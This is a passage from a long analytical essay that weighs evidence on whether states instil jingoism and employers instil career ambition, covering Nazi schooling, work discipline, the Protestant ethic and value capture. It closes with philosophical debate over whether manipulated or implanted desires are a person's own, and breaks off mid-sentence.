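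Paglayan's evidence covers what governments did and why, and it makes the motive behind mass schooling look less benevolent than textbooks usually suggest. She does not measure whether the pupils became obedient. Obedience is different from jingoism, even if an obedient population is easier to lead into a war. A government worried about rebellion wants people to stay quietly at home, and it might especially want to avoid making them eager to fight.

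### How much depends on existing prejudice

Many researchers doubt that propaganda does much to change minds. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. In his view, people compare what they hear with what they already think, and give little weight to sources they have no reason to trust. He thinks propaganda succeeds mostly by telling people what they were already inclined to believe, or by giving them an excuse to act on it. He adds that people often hold false beliefs without acting on them, which would fit the mixed evidence from China on behaviour.

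Voigtländer and Voth acknowledge that earlier scientific studies of indoctrination had typically found few systematic effects. They also cite the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, who thought propaganda works only if it broadly agrees with what people already believe. Their data partly support him. They looked at how each district voted between 1890 and 1912, when several parties campaigned on little but hostility to Jews. About a century later, just over 2 percent of respondents were committed antisemites in the third of districts where these parties had done worst, compared with nearly 8 percent in the third where they had done best. Growing up under the Nazis also made more difference in the districts that had voted for these parties.

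But it made some difference everywhere. According to their regression, people born in the 1930s were about 4 percentage points more likely than other generations to be committed antisemites even where the antisemitic parties had won no votes. Where those parties had averaged 10 percent of the vote, the gap was about 8 points. The researchers counted districts where no antisemitic candidate had stood as having no such votes, so some of those districts may have been more prejudiced than the record shows. They report similar results when they leave these districts out.

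Radio seems to have depended more heavily on existing prejudice. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism, and reduced support for Nazi policies where antisemitism had historically been weak. Adults in tolerant towns could compare the broadcasts with the Jewish neighbours they knew, and could switch the radio off, whereas young children there had less to compare their lessons with and had to attend. Voigtländer and Voth quote a former member of the Hitler Youth who thought that children like him had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition, and that few were. If he was right, Mercier's argument is strongest for adults with other sources of information, and much weaker for children with none.

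Prejudice that existed before the Nazis was not necessarily natural. *Hatred transformed*, Voigtländer and Voth's article about their wider research, reports that towns which had attacked their Jews in 1350, at the time of the Black Death, were still more antisemitic than other towns in the 1920s and 1930s. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) finds evidence that parents pass such attitudes to their children. A preacher or a town council may have had selfish reasons for blaming the Jews for the plague, and people may have been repeating the accusation to their children ever since. If a district was already prejudiced in 1890, we can't tell from the voting records whether the prejudice came from someone else's earlier propaganda or arose without anyone planning it.

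People's readiness to take sides probably goes deeper than the influence of leaders and states. Voigtländer and Voth cite studies from several countries in which children too young for school already favoured their own group and disliked others. In experiments around 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred. The boys then gave more money to members of their own group, though no state had taught them to be loyal to it.

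This favouritism is very different from wanting a war, however, and it doesn't determine who the enemy is. Glaeser points out that Americans from the North and the South were very similar in 1861, when they began killing each other, while peoples who look quite different often live together in peace. If group loyalty were the whole explanation, the targets of people's hatred would not change so much. It seems more likely that the disposition is old and circumstances, often including leaders, determine where people direct it. The Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, for example, roused his followers by reminding them of a battle that the Turks had won in 1389. Serbs had known that story for six centuries, and for most of that time it had not led them to attack their neighbours.

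### The four conditions applied to jingoism

To install a value, an actor must first cause people to hold it, and there is good evidence that actors can cause nationalist votes and attitudes. The evidence comes from several countries and from study designs with different weaknesses. In Germany and Croatia, researchers observed effects on behaviour as well as on survey answers.

Purpose is also fairly easy to document for states, because they write down what they want schools to teach. But these aims are not always selfish. Some of the officials who planned China's textbooks may have thought that trusting the government would be good for the students. The Nazi case is complicated because many Nazi leaders believed what they taught. Glaeser notes that the young Hitler seems to have got some of his antisemitism from a tabloid, which was presumably published mainly to sell copies. The regime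 still wanted racially hostile citizens for a project of its own, so its schooling meets the condition. A schoolteacher who sincerely repeated the same lesson to protect her pupils does not meet it, although she was part of a system that did.

The only strong evidence that installed attitudes persist comes from the German generation born in the 1930s. They kept their antisemitic views for fifty years after the regime had gone, with no reward for doing so, in a country whose schools, laws and leaders had come to condemn antisemitism. Voigtländer and Voth also found more antisemitism among people born after 1945, and even after 1975, in towns where Nazi indoctrination had worked best. Those people never attended a Nazi school. If their parents and neighbours passed on these attitudes with no ulterior purpose, then the attitudes derive from an installed value but were not themselves installed,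 at least on a strict reading of the definition.

None of the studies shows that people held the attitude for its own sake. The three questions that define a committed antisemite are about beliefs, two about what Jews do and one about who was to blame for a crime. Someone who answers yes to all three may want to keep Jews at a distance only because he believes these falsehoods, which would make his hostility as instrumental as that of Glaeser's voters. The questions about having a Jewish neighbour or relative come closer to measuring a preference, but they don't reveal the reason for it. To find that out, researchers would have had to correct the beliefs and ask again, as others have done with Russians and the war in Ukraine. If a belief survives fifty years of public refutation, something other than evidence may well sustain it. That could be a hatred its holder has come to value, but it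 could also be family loyalty or a reluctance to admit having been wrong.

Hatred of a minority at home is not quite jingoism either. Only the study of Croatian villages measured hostility towards a neighbouring nation, and the effect it found was one the broadcasters had not intended. None of the studies asked people whether they wanted their country to dominate another one, or to fight when it was under no threat. So there is a good deal of evidence that power-hungry leaders fan jingoism, if that means directing an existing loyalty against a particular enemy and winning votes by it, but very little that they create it from nothing. An intermediate possibility is that a state with complete control over a child's education can turn ordinary group loyalty into lifelong hatred. The German evidence makes that likely for antisemitism. Researchers could test it for jingoism by waiting until the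 students who used China's old and new textbooks are in their fifties, then asking them what their country should do to its neighbours.

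## Where the drive for career success comes from

The LessWrong commenter attributed to employers whatever value people place on career success beyond money and enjoyment of the work. But that value could also come from schools, parents, religion or competition for status.

Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb came close to carrying out this subtraction in *Changing Identity* (2014), using German survey data on unemployed people who reached retirement. These people had no job before or after retiring, so enjoyment of work couldn't explain a change in how they felt, and the researchers took changes in income into account. Long-term unemployed people became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job reported hardly any change. The researchers think this is because society expects people of working age, but not pensioners,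 to have a job. Some of the improvement may just be relief at no longer having to apply for jobs.

Neighbours seem to help enforce this expectation. In 1997 the Swiss voted on whether to cut unemployment benefits. In *The Role of Social Work Norms in Job Searching and Subjective Well-Being* (2004), Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive measured how strongly each community believed that people ought to work by the share that voted for the cut. Where this norm was stronger, unemployed people found jobs sooner, and being unemployed made them unhappier. Voters may be more willing to cut benefits where jobs are easy to find, which would explain the shorter searches but would less clearly explain the greater unhappiness.

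So money and enjoyment are not the whole explanation. But both studies concern the norm of having a job, whereas the commenter was writing about the wish to succeed. A night porter who never seeks promotion satisfies that norm as fully as a chief executive does. Much of the evidence on work values concerns related traits, such as punctuality or loyalty to a firm, which an employer could instil in someone with no ambition.

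### Why a firm would want to change its workers

On their first day at West Point, the American army's officer academy, cadets strip to their underwear, have their hair cut off and repeat a salute until they get it right. In *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* (2005), the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton describe the academy's programme as an attempt to change what cadets want, so that they share the army's goals. Standard economic models treat preferences as fixed, so they cannot represent such a programme. Akerlof and Kranton therefore added a worker's identity to a standard model of pay.

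A worker in their model is either an insider, who identifies with the firm and thinks she ought to work hard for it, or an outsider, who thinks she ought to do as little as possible. Her utility, or overall satisfaction, is

$$U=\ln y-e+I_c-t_c\,|e^*(c)-e|.$$

Here $y$ is her income, $e$ is her effort, $c$ is her category (insider or outsider), and $I_c$ is the satisfaction she gets from belonging to it. The last term is her discomfort at falling short of her ideal. It grows with the distance between her actual effort and $e^*(c)$, the ideal effort for her category, and $t_c$ measures how much that distance bothers her.

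Suppose working hard for a week is as unpleasant to a worker as losing £10. If she has no feelings about the firm, it has to offer her a £10 bonus. If she identifies with the firm and would feel £6 worse for shirking, a £4 bonus is enough. A firm with 100 such workers saves £600 a week, so a £20,000 training programme that turned them all into insiders would pay for itself in 34 weeks. An outsider who feels £6 worse for working hard, because he thinks of it as giving in to the boss, needs a £16 bonus.

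A firm often can't see how hard people work and has to pay for results, which makes identity even more valuable. Suppose that hard work raises the chance of a good result from 50 to 75 percent. Working hard then raises a worker's expected pay by only a quarter of the bonus for a good result, so the bonus has to be £40 to make up for £10 of effort. The insider needs a bonus of only £16. Workers also dislike having so much of their pay depend on luck, so a firm that relies on large bonuses must offer higher average pay. The insider's smaller bonus saves the firm part of this cost too.

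In the model, employers invest most in identity where it is easy to instil and effort is hard to observe. Armies fit this well, since many recruits already like the military and nobody can measure effort in battle. Pay also differs much less between ranks in the American military than in companies, as the model predicts. Akerlof and Kranton acknowledge that this might instead be because the army can't hire senior officers from outside, so it has to pay junior ones well enough to attract future generals.

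All this gives a firm a good reason to instil loyalty, but a much weaker one to instil a general drive for career success. An engineer who wants to be a vice-president could leave for any rival that offers her the title, so a firm that paid to make her ambitious would partly be helping its competitors. The firm gains more from making her want the next grade in its own hierarchy, particularly if rival firms don't recognise that grade.

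Many workers identify with their employers. In an American survey from 1991, Akerlof and Kranton found that 82 percent of employees rejected the statement that they had little loyalty to their organisation, and 90 percent were proud to work for it. They suggest three possible reasons. Firms may have invested in their workers' identity, workers may have chosen firms whose values they already shared, or workers may have adopted the firm's values to feel better about the job they had. Only the first would be installation. The figures differed little between blue-collar and white-collar workers, which counts slightly against the first explanation, because we would expect firms to invest more in workers whose effort is hard to see.

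We can learn more about how a firm might do it from descriptions of particular workplaces. Akerlof and Kranton retell the story of Shirley, who made photocopies at a Philadelphia law firm for a contractor known by the pseudonym Reproco. The company trained its staff to put up with insults from clients. When a lawyer was rude to her, Shirley kept her temper by thinking of herself as "a Reproco person". The company had an obvious interest in this attitude and a programme to instil it. But she was proud of behaving well in a humble job, and nothing in the story suggests that she wanted a higher one. Mike, a steelworker in Illinois, hated his foreman, sometimes dented the steel slightly on purpose, and got into fights in taverns after work. He worked hard for the money, and his employer had evidently not made him want anything else.

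### From Saint Monday to the factory bell

Early industrial employers had the more basic problem of getting people to come to work. In *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism* (1967), the historian E. P. Thompson found that men who controlled their own working lives tended to alternate between intense labour and idleness. Shoemakers, tailors, miners and many others kept "Saint Monday", an unofficial holiday that they often spent drinking. In the Staffordshire potteries of the 1830s and 1840s, people made up for the slow start to the week by working fourteen and sometimes sixteen hours a day from Wednesday to Saturday.

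Employers wrote rules against these habits. Around 1700 the Crowley ironworks had a law book of more than 100,000 words. Under its rules, a monitor docked each man's hours for time spent smoking, singing, quarrelling or reading the news. Some factory masters later put the clocks forward in the morning and back at night, and one confiscated a worker's watch for telling the others the time. Such rules could change people's behaviour without changing what they valued.

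Other reformers of the time did want to change people's values. In 1770 William Temple proposed sending poor children to workhouses at the age of four and keeping them busy for at least twelve hours a day. He didn't mind whether they earned their keep. He hoped they would become "so habituated to constant employment that it would at length prove agreeable and entertaining". Temple clearly intended to install a value, though his proposal shows only what he wanted to happen.

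The pottery owner Josiah Wedgwood rewarded punctual workers, fined late ones and introduced the first recorded system of clocking in, but when he was no longer there to enforce it, the potters seem to have gone back to many of their old ways. This suggests that he had trained them to obey him without giving them a lasting value. Thompson also describes how the first generation of factory workers learned from their masters that time mattered, the second campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay. He took this to show that workers had accepted their employers' way of thinking about time. But people who demand extra pay for extra hours are treating time as something to sell, and they may still prefer to be elsewhere.

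Thompson thought that workers internalised the discipline to some extent. By the 1830s and 1840s, observers often said that English workers were more regular than Irish ones, and he suggests that the English had perhaps lost some of their capacity to relax in the old, uninhibited ways, which would be a deep change in a person. But he doubted that the process was ever complete, and noted that nobody can measure a population's sense of time. Kevin Birth's *Capital flows, itinerant laborers, and time* (2022) argues that Thompson's account is incomplete, partly because Thompson did not understand how pre-industrial societies thought about time. The masters wanted regular work rather than ambition, which might have led a potter to open a rival pottery.

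The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a different account of what employers did with the value of work. In *Hijacked* (2023), she argues that the idle and predatory rich took over the work ethic and turned it against workers while exempting themselves. Puritan ministers had developed the ethic in the seventeenth century as a set of virtues that included industry and frugality, partly to criticise such people. Two versions later emerged. In the one Anderson calls progressive, people who do useful work deserve respect, decent pay and safe conditions. In the conservative one, they owe their employers relentless toil and obedience, and poverty is a sign of bad character.

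If Anderson is right, employers and their allies took the already established value of hard work and changed who benefited from it. Workers also used it for their own ends, for example to argue that those who do the work deserve a larger share of the proceeds. Her evidence comes mainly from philosophers, economists and the policies they influenced, so it shows how powerful people used the work ethic more clearly than how deeply ordinary workers felt it. Some of those policies also worked by threat, since people left with no way to live except wage labour will work whether or not they think work is noble.

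Anderson admits that she is steeped in the work ethic herself. She is restless in leisure, eager to get back to work, and says she lives to work. She also says these habits have brought her interesting work, autonomy and honoured achievements. Her case shows that the commenter's subtraction is hard to carry out on a real person, because her enjoyment and her drive have developed together. Someone who cares intensely about her work probably enjoys it more because she cares.

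### What schools reward

The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argued in *Schooling in Capitalist America* (1976) that American schools shape future workers, saving employers the expense of doing it themselves. In their view, relationships inside a school correspond to those in a workplace. Pupils take orders from teachers as workers do from managers, and work for grades as workers do for wages, so the arrangement seems normal by the time they leave school. Bowles and Gintis described education as one of the ways dominant elites try to reproduce a hierarchical division of labour in people's minds.

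Bowles and Gintis reported that teachers gave dependable and persevering pupils better grades than their test scores would predict, and gave creative and independent pupils worse ones. Supervisors also seemed to like dependability and perseverance in their staff. These qualities make someone a reliable subordinate, but a person may have them without much wanting to be in charge. Bowles and Gintis came closer to explaining the drive for success when they wrote that the upper levels of education prepare people for jobs with little supervision, and so encourage them to adopt the organisation's aims as their own.

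Later evidence on the theory is mixed. Researchers re-examining it found only a loose overlap between the traits that schools reward and those that go with a better job or higher income. Sociologists have also objected, as ReviseSociology's *Bowles and Gintis* (2017) notes, that the theory treats pupils as passively absorbing what they are taught. Paul Willis, in *Learning to Labour* (1977), followed a group of working-class boys in the English Midlands who mocked their teachers and despised the pupils who obeyed them. The boys went into factory jobs anyway, without having absorbed the school's values. In 2002 Bowles and Gintis distanced themselves from a more traditional Marxist account of how mass schooling developed, according to ReviseSociology, but they still held that schools reward the personality traits employers want.

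A subtler version of the idea works without an elite planning it. In *Incentive-Enhancing Preferences* (2001), Bowles, Gintis and Melissa Osborne start from the fact that some people are easier to motivate than others. Of two clerks with equal test scores, one may think a great deal about where she will be in five years, while the other thinks mostly about the weekend. The prospect of promotion or dismissal motivates the first much more, so she is worth more to an employer. The paper points out that people generally have reason to care about the preferences of those they deal with, because those preferences affect how well incentives work. It found that one such trait, a person's sense of control over what happens to them, had a significant influence on earnings.

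Workers with traits that are useful to employers earn more, which would give parents and teachers a good reason to encourage those traits even if no employer asked them to. Families and schools pass on the traits that earn more, and this supplies the feedback that a functional explanation needs without anyone having to install the traits.

Bowles and colleagues add that, unlike cognitive skills, these traits don't necessarily benefit the people who have them. A clerk who lies awake worrying about her next appraisal is easy to motivate, but she may well be less happy than one who looks forward to the weekend. So a preference can raise someone's pay while lowering their welfare, though that alone doesn't show where the preference came from.

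### Parents and preachers

Parents were shaping children's attitudes to work long before large firms existed. In *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (2008), Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti model parents as choosing which preferences to encourage in a child based on how they expect the child to earn a living.

A simplified version divides life into two halves. A labourer's son will earn 30 in each half, while an artisan's son will earn 10 as an apprentice and 60 as a master. Suppose an impatient child gives the second half a weight of 0.5 and a patient child gives it 0.9. Teaching patience then adds 0.4 × 30 = 12 to the value the labourer's son places on his life, and 0.4 × 60 = 24 to the value the artisan's son places on his. If parents make the effort to teach patience only when it adds more than 18, only the artisans will do it. Landowners live on rents that don't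 depend on how hard they work, so they teach their children to appreciate leisure instead.

Doepke and Zilibotti use this model to explain why the British middle classes overtook the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Artisans and merchants had raised patient, hard-working children because their old trades rewarded those traits, and these children were best placed to profit from the new industries. They built the model to fit this history, so the fit is not strong evidence for it. Still, the model shows how a drive to work and save could have arisen before the factories that profited from it.

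If parents instil ambition for the child's own good, it isn't installed in the strict sense. But a father who pushes his daughter into law so that he can boast about her does meet the condition of serving one's own ends. Employers also influence which ambitions parents encourage, because they decide which traits to pay for. But a firm that pays surgeons well hasn't installed a love of surgery in a child just because the salaries led the child's mother to encourage it.

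Religion is the oldest of the five explanations in the academic literature. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), the sociologist Max Weber traced the modern devotion to work partly to Calvinism. Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save and that nothing they did could change this. Weber argued that believers longed for a sign that they were among the saved, and came to treat disciplined work and the success it brought as that sign. Because they also disapproved of luxury, they put their profits back into their businesses. In his account, people kept pursuing success even after the religious belief had faded.

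Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann tested a rival explanation in *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009). Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were richer than Catholic ones, but they were also more literate, because Protestant reformers wanted everyone to read the Bible. Richer places might have been more likely to become Protestant, so Becker and Woessmann used each county's distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught and from which the Reformation spread. They found that Protestantism led to prosperity, and that higher literacy could account for most of the difference.

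This leaves little of Prussian wealth for the work ethic to explain. Protestants may still have had a special attachment to work, because people can value work a great deal without getting rich. André van Hoorn and Robbert Maseland tested this more directly in *Does a Protestant Work Ethic Exist?* (2013), using surveys from 82 societies. Unemployment reduced people's well-being more if they were Protestant, and more again if they lived in a historically Protestant society. So religion may well have contributed to the norm of having a job, but wanting a job is different from wanting a high-status career.

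The preachers also came before the factories. Thompson quotes the Puritan minister Richard Baxter, who in 1673 told readers to treat every minute "as a most precious thing", and who seems to have been thinking of merchants and tradesmen. Baxter wanted to save their souls. Later moralists were closer to employers. At the request of the town's officers, the Manchester clergyman John Clayton wrote his 1755 pamphlet telling the poor to get up early. In one of Hannah More's tracts, a farmer pays his labourers on a Saturday night and thinks of the Last Judgement, when, as on payday, it will be too late to make up for idleness. By then at least some people were using the religious value to get more work out of others, much as Anderson describes.

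### Competition for status

The remaining explanation is that people want success because it makes others look up to them. Cameron Anderson, John Angus Hildreth and Laura Howland's review of the psychological research, *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015), defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others. This definition separates status from money and power, so status is the kind of thing that would remain after the commenter's subtraction.

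"Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?", a 2015 review, concluded that it is. People's self-esteem, well-being and health appear to depend on how much status others give them. People keep track of where they stand, choose settings in which they will rank higher, and react strongly when someone threatens their position. The desire doesn't seem to be just a form of the need to belong, since someone can feel fully accepted by a group and still mind being at the bottom of it. The pattern also held in both sexes and across cultures, ages and personalities. Most people whom psychologists study have been through schools and jobs, so the research can't fully rule out the influence of either, but employers seem unlikely to have produced something so widespread.

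Competition can then intensify the drive without anyone encouraging it. If ten colleagues want one promotion and one of them starts staying until seven, the others have a reason to stay until eight. Only one gets the promotion, and the other nine have given up their evenings for nothing. The employer benefits from the extra hours whether or not it started the competition.

People may want status everywhere, but that doesn't explain why they seek it through a career, because societies differ greatly in what they give status for. Thompson cites the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu on the Kabyle peasants of Algeria, who regarded haste as bad manners combined with "diabolical ambition". They would presumably have lost respect for someone who behaved like a rising young lawyer. The landowners in Doepke and Zilibotti's history expected each other to have refined tastes in leisure.

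Fellow workers may even award status for holding back. For *Manufacturing Consent* (1982), the sociologist Michael Burawoy spent ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago factory that Donald Roy had studied thirty years earlier. Operators received an hourly wage or a piece rate, whichever came to more. As Akerlof and Kranton retell it, the men turned reaching the piece-rate target into a game they called "making out", and a man had to play it well to have any standing in the shop. But they also had a rule against earning more than 140 percent of base pay, because they feared that management would investigate and reset the rates. Producing too much put an operator at odds with the others as much as producing too little.

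### Value capture

The men in the machine shop treated the pay from making out less as a goal than as the score in a game. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen proposes a theory of how scores come to matter in this way. He describes a person with rich and subtle values who enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, which then takes over the person's reasoning. His examples include step counts on a fitness tracker, grade averages and academic citation rates.

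Suppose a nurse takes a hospital job because she wants to look after people well. Good care includes many things that are hard to compare, such as noticing when a patient is frightened or knowing when to leave a family alone. The hospital scores nurses from 1 to 5, mostly on how quickly they finish tasks and how complete their records are, and promotes the highest scorers. At first she cares about the score because it affects her pay. A few years later she plans her shifts around it, feels that a week with a 5 was a good week, and no longer asks whether her patients would agree. She now has a drive for career success that she didn't have when she started, and she would probably still describe it as wanting to be a good nurse.

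Nguyen thinks that people are vulnerable to this because simple measures have advantages. A number is easier to think with and to defend to other people than a vague ideal. The nurse can quickly tell her parents that she got a 5, but explaining what she did for the man in bed twelve would take much longer. The drawback is that she stops revising her idea of good nursing as she gains experience. Institutions also design measures for their own needs, such as comparing hundreds of people quickly, so these measures leave out much of what matters to each person.

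Value capture fits the drive for career success better than deliberate indoctrination does. It explains why people so often strive for job grades and titles that mean nothing to outsiders. It could also explain how an incentive apparently became a goal for a manager at an accounting firm, quoted by Akerlof and Kranton, who said that after a while exceeding his targets "had nothing to do with the bonuses".

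But value capture need not be installation. The hospital may have wanted the scores only to decide whom to promote, just as a school may rank its pupils to help universities choose among them. Nguyen also makes a philosophical argument from recognisable examples, and does not measure how many people this happens to or how long it lasts. If a nurse forgets about her score a month after leaving the hospital, she had a habit that depended on her surroundings rather than a lasting value.

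### Creating a drive and directing one

The commenter's claim could mean that employers created the wish for success, or that they directed an existing wish towards the kind of success that suits them. The evidence for the first reading is much weaker. People in very different cultures want status. Puritan ministers preached hard work before there were factories, and artisans had their own reasons to teach it to their children. Even the employers with the clearest intentions mostly wanted punctuality or loyalty, and it is far from clear that they produced lasting change in either.

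There is also no comparison group. A convincing test would take similar people, expose only some of them to a firm's training or promotion ladder, and ask both groups years later how much they cared about professional success. The closest evidence is the German finding that people who retired from a job were, on average, about as satisfied afterwards as before. If employers had given most of them a deep need for success at work, we might expect retirement to make them less satisfied. This is weak evidence, because a retired director can still be proud of having held the job, and a minority may be miserable even if the average barely changes.

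Employers decide which jobs exist, what their titles are and what a person has to do to get one, and they profit when people compete for them. They can therefore influence what counts as success even if they have little influence on how much people want to succeed. They plausibly do this through promotion ladders, company training and performance scores, and at least some firms use these with the declared aim of changing what employees care about. How much of a typical person's ambition comes from this influence is unknown. Schools, parents and colleagues encourage the same ambitions for their own reasons, so removing the employer's influence alone might change very little.

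Calling the desire irrational is harder to justify on either reading. Wanting the respect of others is not a mistake in reasoning, and pursuing a career is a sensible way to earn it in a society that respects professional success. The nurse is more plausibly mistaken, since her score has displaced something she cared about more. But to find that out, she would have to compare the score with what she originally wanted from nursing, because knowing who designed it would not tell her.

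## What it means to endorse a preference

People who know where their ambition came from are often glad to have it. Elizabeth Anderson, for example, wrote a history of how the powerful exploited the work ethic, and still says she lives to work. Philosophers have argued about whether approval like hers makes a desire a person's own since at least 1971, when Harry Frankfurt published *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*.

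### Frankfurt and Watson

Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire, and if she wishes she didn't want cigarettes, she also has a second-order desire. Frankfurt was mainly interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He contrasts these with the case of a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug, to understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it.

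Frankfurt then compared several addicts, all of whom will take their drug whatever they think about it. An unwilling addict wants not to act on his craving, so when he gives in he can say that a force other than his own moved him. Another addict never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. Frankfurt called such people wantons and put animals and small children in the same category. A willing addict is delighted with his craving. According to course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt held that the willing addict takes the drug freely even though he lacks free will. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains that he lacks it because the desire he acts on only happens to be one he wants to act on. On Frankfurt's account, a desire is your own if you want it to move you.

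Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that second-order volitions are only more desires. Adding them to an inner conflict gives none of the competing desires special authority, and a person may not care which of his second-order desires wins. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing himself decisively to one desire. Watson called this arbitrary, and Frankfurt later admitted that his account of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure", as Peeters notes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

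Watson's alternative relies on the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. He sees nothing good in doing this, not even a good that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, define a good and defensible life. People act freely to the extent that these values move them.

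Watson also discussed desires that come from upbringing. A woman may be strongly averse to divorce because of how her parents raised her, even though she sees no reason to continue her marriage. She may say that divorce is wicked, and feel guilty if she divorces. Watson thought her aversion is still not one of her values, because it persists whatever she judges to be best. On his account, neither moral language nor guilt is enough to show that someone values what their upbringing taught them to want.

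### An ambitious lawyer and a jingoist

A lawyer works until nine most evenings because she wants to become a partner. If the wish fades during a holiday, she worries and hopes it will come back. Ilse, who wants her country to dominate its neighbour, is proud of that wish and wants it to decide her vote. Both desires pass Frankfurt's test. They also pass Watson's if the lawyer calmly judges that a distinguished career is part of a good life and Ilse calmly judges that great nations ought to rule lesser ones.

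The accounts disagree about someone who likes having a desire but doesn't think its object good. Suppose Ilse wants to keep her hostility because it reminds her of her grandfather's war stories, but on calm reflection sees nothing good in one nation ruling another. The hostility is her own by Frankfurt's test but not by Watson's. The lawyer might have the opposite problem, judging that becoming a partner is worth the effort but being so tired that she wishes she didn't have the ambition. Watson would expect this to be unusual, since a reason for doing something is normally also a reason for wanting to be moved to do it.

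Watson later conceded, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that people can wholeheartedly make a choice that they don't judge best. The lawyer may believe that she should spend the evening with her children and still throw herself into a case without feeling that something alien has taken her over. His original test is therefore too strict as an account of which desires are a person's own. It may still be the better test of endorsement, since approving of a desire on reflection seems to require seeing some value in what it aims at.

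### Installing the approval as well

Frankfurt and Watson both look at how a person's attitudes fit together now. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza objected that any process could produce such a fit, including brainwashing, as Talbert (2009) explains in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*. Someone who can install a desire can presumably also install approval of it, and it may be hard to install one without the other. A firm that wants ambitious staff is likely to tell them that ambition is admirable, and a ministry that teaches children to despise a neighbouring country will probably teach them that despising it is patriotic.

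Asking whether the person approves of their approval doesn't help, because the installer could have produced that attitude too. Watson's account has the same weakness. He observed that nobody can step back from all their values at once, so a person who reflects calmly, but relies on values the installer changed, will tend to endorse the installed preference.

The philosopher Alfred Mele designed a case to show this, and Taylor Cyr retells it in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy. Beth has refined her values through years of reflection, and is confident that her life has a breadth and richness that long days in the office would destroy.

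Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires a team of psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and they conclude that it is how she ranks her values. He then has a team of brainwashers give Beth the same ranking and erase every value that competes with it. Soon afterwards Beth stays late at the office to review a manuscript for a journal, which she would not have done before.

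Beth would say that she wants her devotion to philosophy to motivate her. She would also say that long days of philosophy make for an excellent life, and give the same reasons as Ann. We can't distinguish the two women by considering only what they now think and want. Yet Ann seems to be acting on her own values, while Beth seems to be acting on values that the dean chose for her.

### Three replies

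*Structuralism* is the view that only a person's present psychology determines whether they are responsible for an action. Structuralists therefore hold that Beth is as responsible for reviewing the manuscript as Ann would be. In *Moral Responsibility* (2025), Mele quotes Frankfurt's claim that it is irrelevant how people come to identify with the motives they act on. Manuel Vargas, another structuralist, imagines that someone gives Beth evil values for a day. He thinks she is responsible for the evil she does that day, even if her old values return the next morning.

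Talbert defends a similar conclusion by arguing that we blame people for the ill will or indifference they show towards others. If Beth injures you out of malice after her transformation, she has treated your suffering as no reason to stop. You resent her for this, and it remains true however she became malicious.

Structuralists still have to explain why Beth seems so different from Ann. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe several attempts. Fischer suggests that people are noticing Beth's lack of autonomy, which he doesn't think responsibility requires. Others suspect that people blame the manipulator so readily that they forget to blame the victim. But in one variant, an electromagnetic storm that nobody caused turns a gentle woman called Natalie into someone who decides to murder her neighbour. The second explanation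 can't account for the view that Natalie is not responsible, because there is no manipulator to blame.

Natalie's case is also a problem for the view that Beth is excused because she is subject to another person's will. De Marco and Cyr, in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, treat cases like Natalie's, where the cause is a natural force, as the typical difficulty for that view.

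*Historicism* is the view that a person's past can disqualify them from being responsible. Mele holds this view, and his most persuasive example is probably a pair of killers, Chuck and Sally. Chuck freely set out to get rid of his qualms about torturing animals, and now enjoys killing people. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists erased her values one night and gave her Chuck's. They left her memory intact, so she wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George. She reflects on the desire, finds that it fits her new values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon. She seems less to blame than Chuck.

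Historicists have to say which pasts keep a person from being responsible, and Mele doesn't think all interference does. In one of his examples, Carl has resolved to stop eating snacks. He gets a couple of moderate urges a day and usually resists them. A prankster gives him one more by flashing a subliminal message, and Carl gives in. Mele thinks Carl may well be responsible for eating the snack. Cyr imagines a series of messages that are harder and harder to resist, ending with one as irresistible as Beth's new values. Unless Mele allows for degrees of responsibility, Carl must go from fully responsible to not responsible at all somewhere in the series, and any such point looks arbitrary.

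Cyr's own view, *history-sensitive structuralism*, is that a person's past can't by itself remove their responsibility but can reduce it. Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript, though less so than Ann would be. Cyr argues that responsibility requires control, which comes in degrees. An expert archer has more control over where the arrow lands than a beginner does. Once people have enough control to be responsible at all, having more control makes them more responsible. They have less control over an action when it stems from a character they did nothing to shape. Cyr compares this with learning about a film villain's terrible past, which often makes us blame the villain less without excusing him completely.

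Michael McKenna distinguishes the two philosophers differently. He thinks victims of manipulation are just as responsible as other people for what they do afterwards, but not responsible for their characters. On this view, Ann deserves credit for her review and for having become such a hard worker, whereas Beth deserves credit only for her review. This would explain some of the difference between them, but not why many people hesitate to hold Sally fully responsible for the murder itself.

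### The argument from constitutive luck

Constitutive luck is luck in being the kind of person you are. Cyr, in *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*, used it to argue against historicism:

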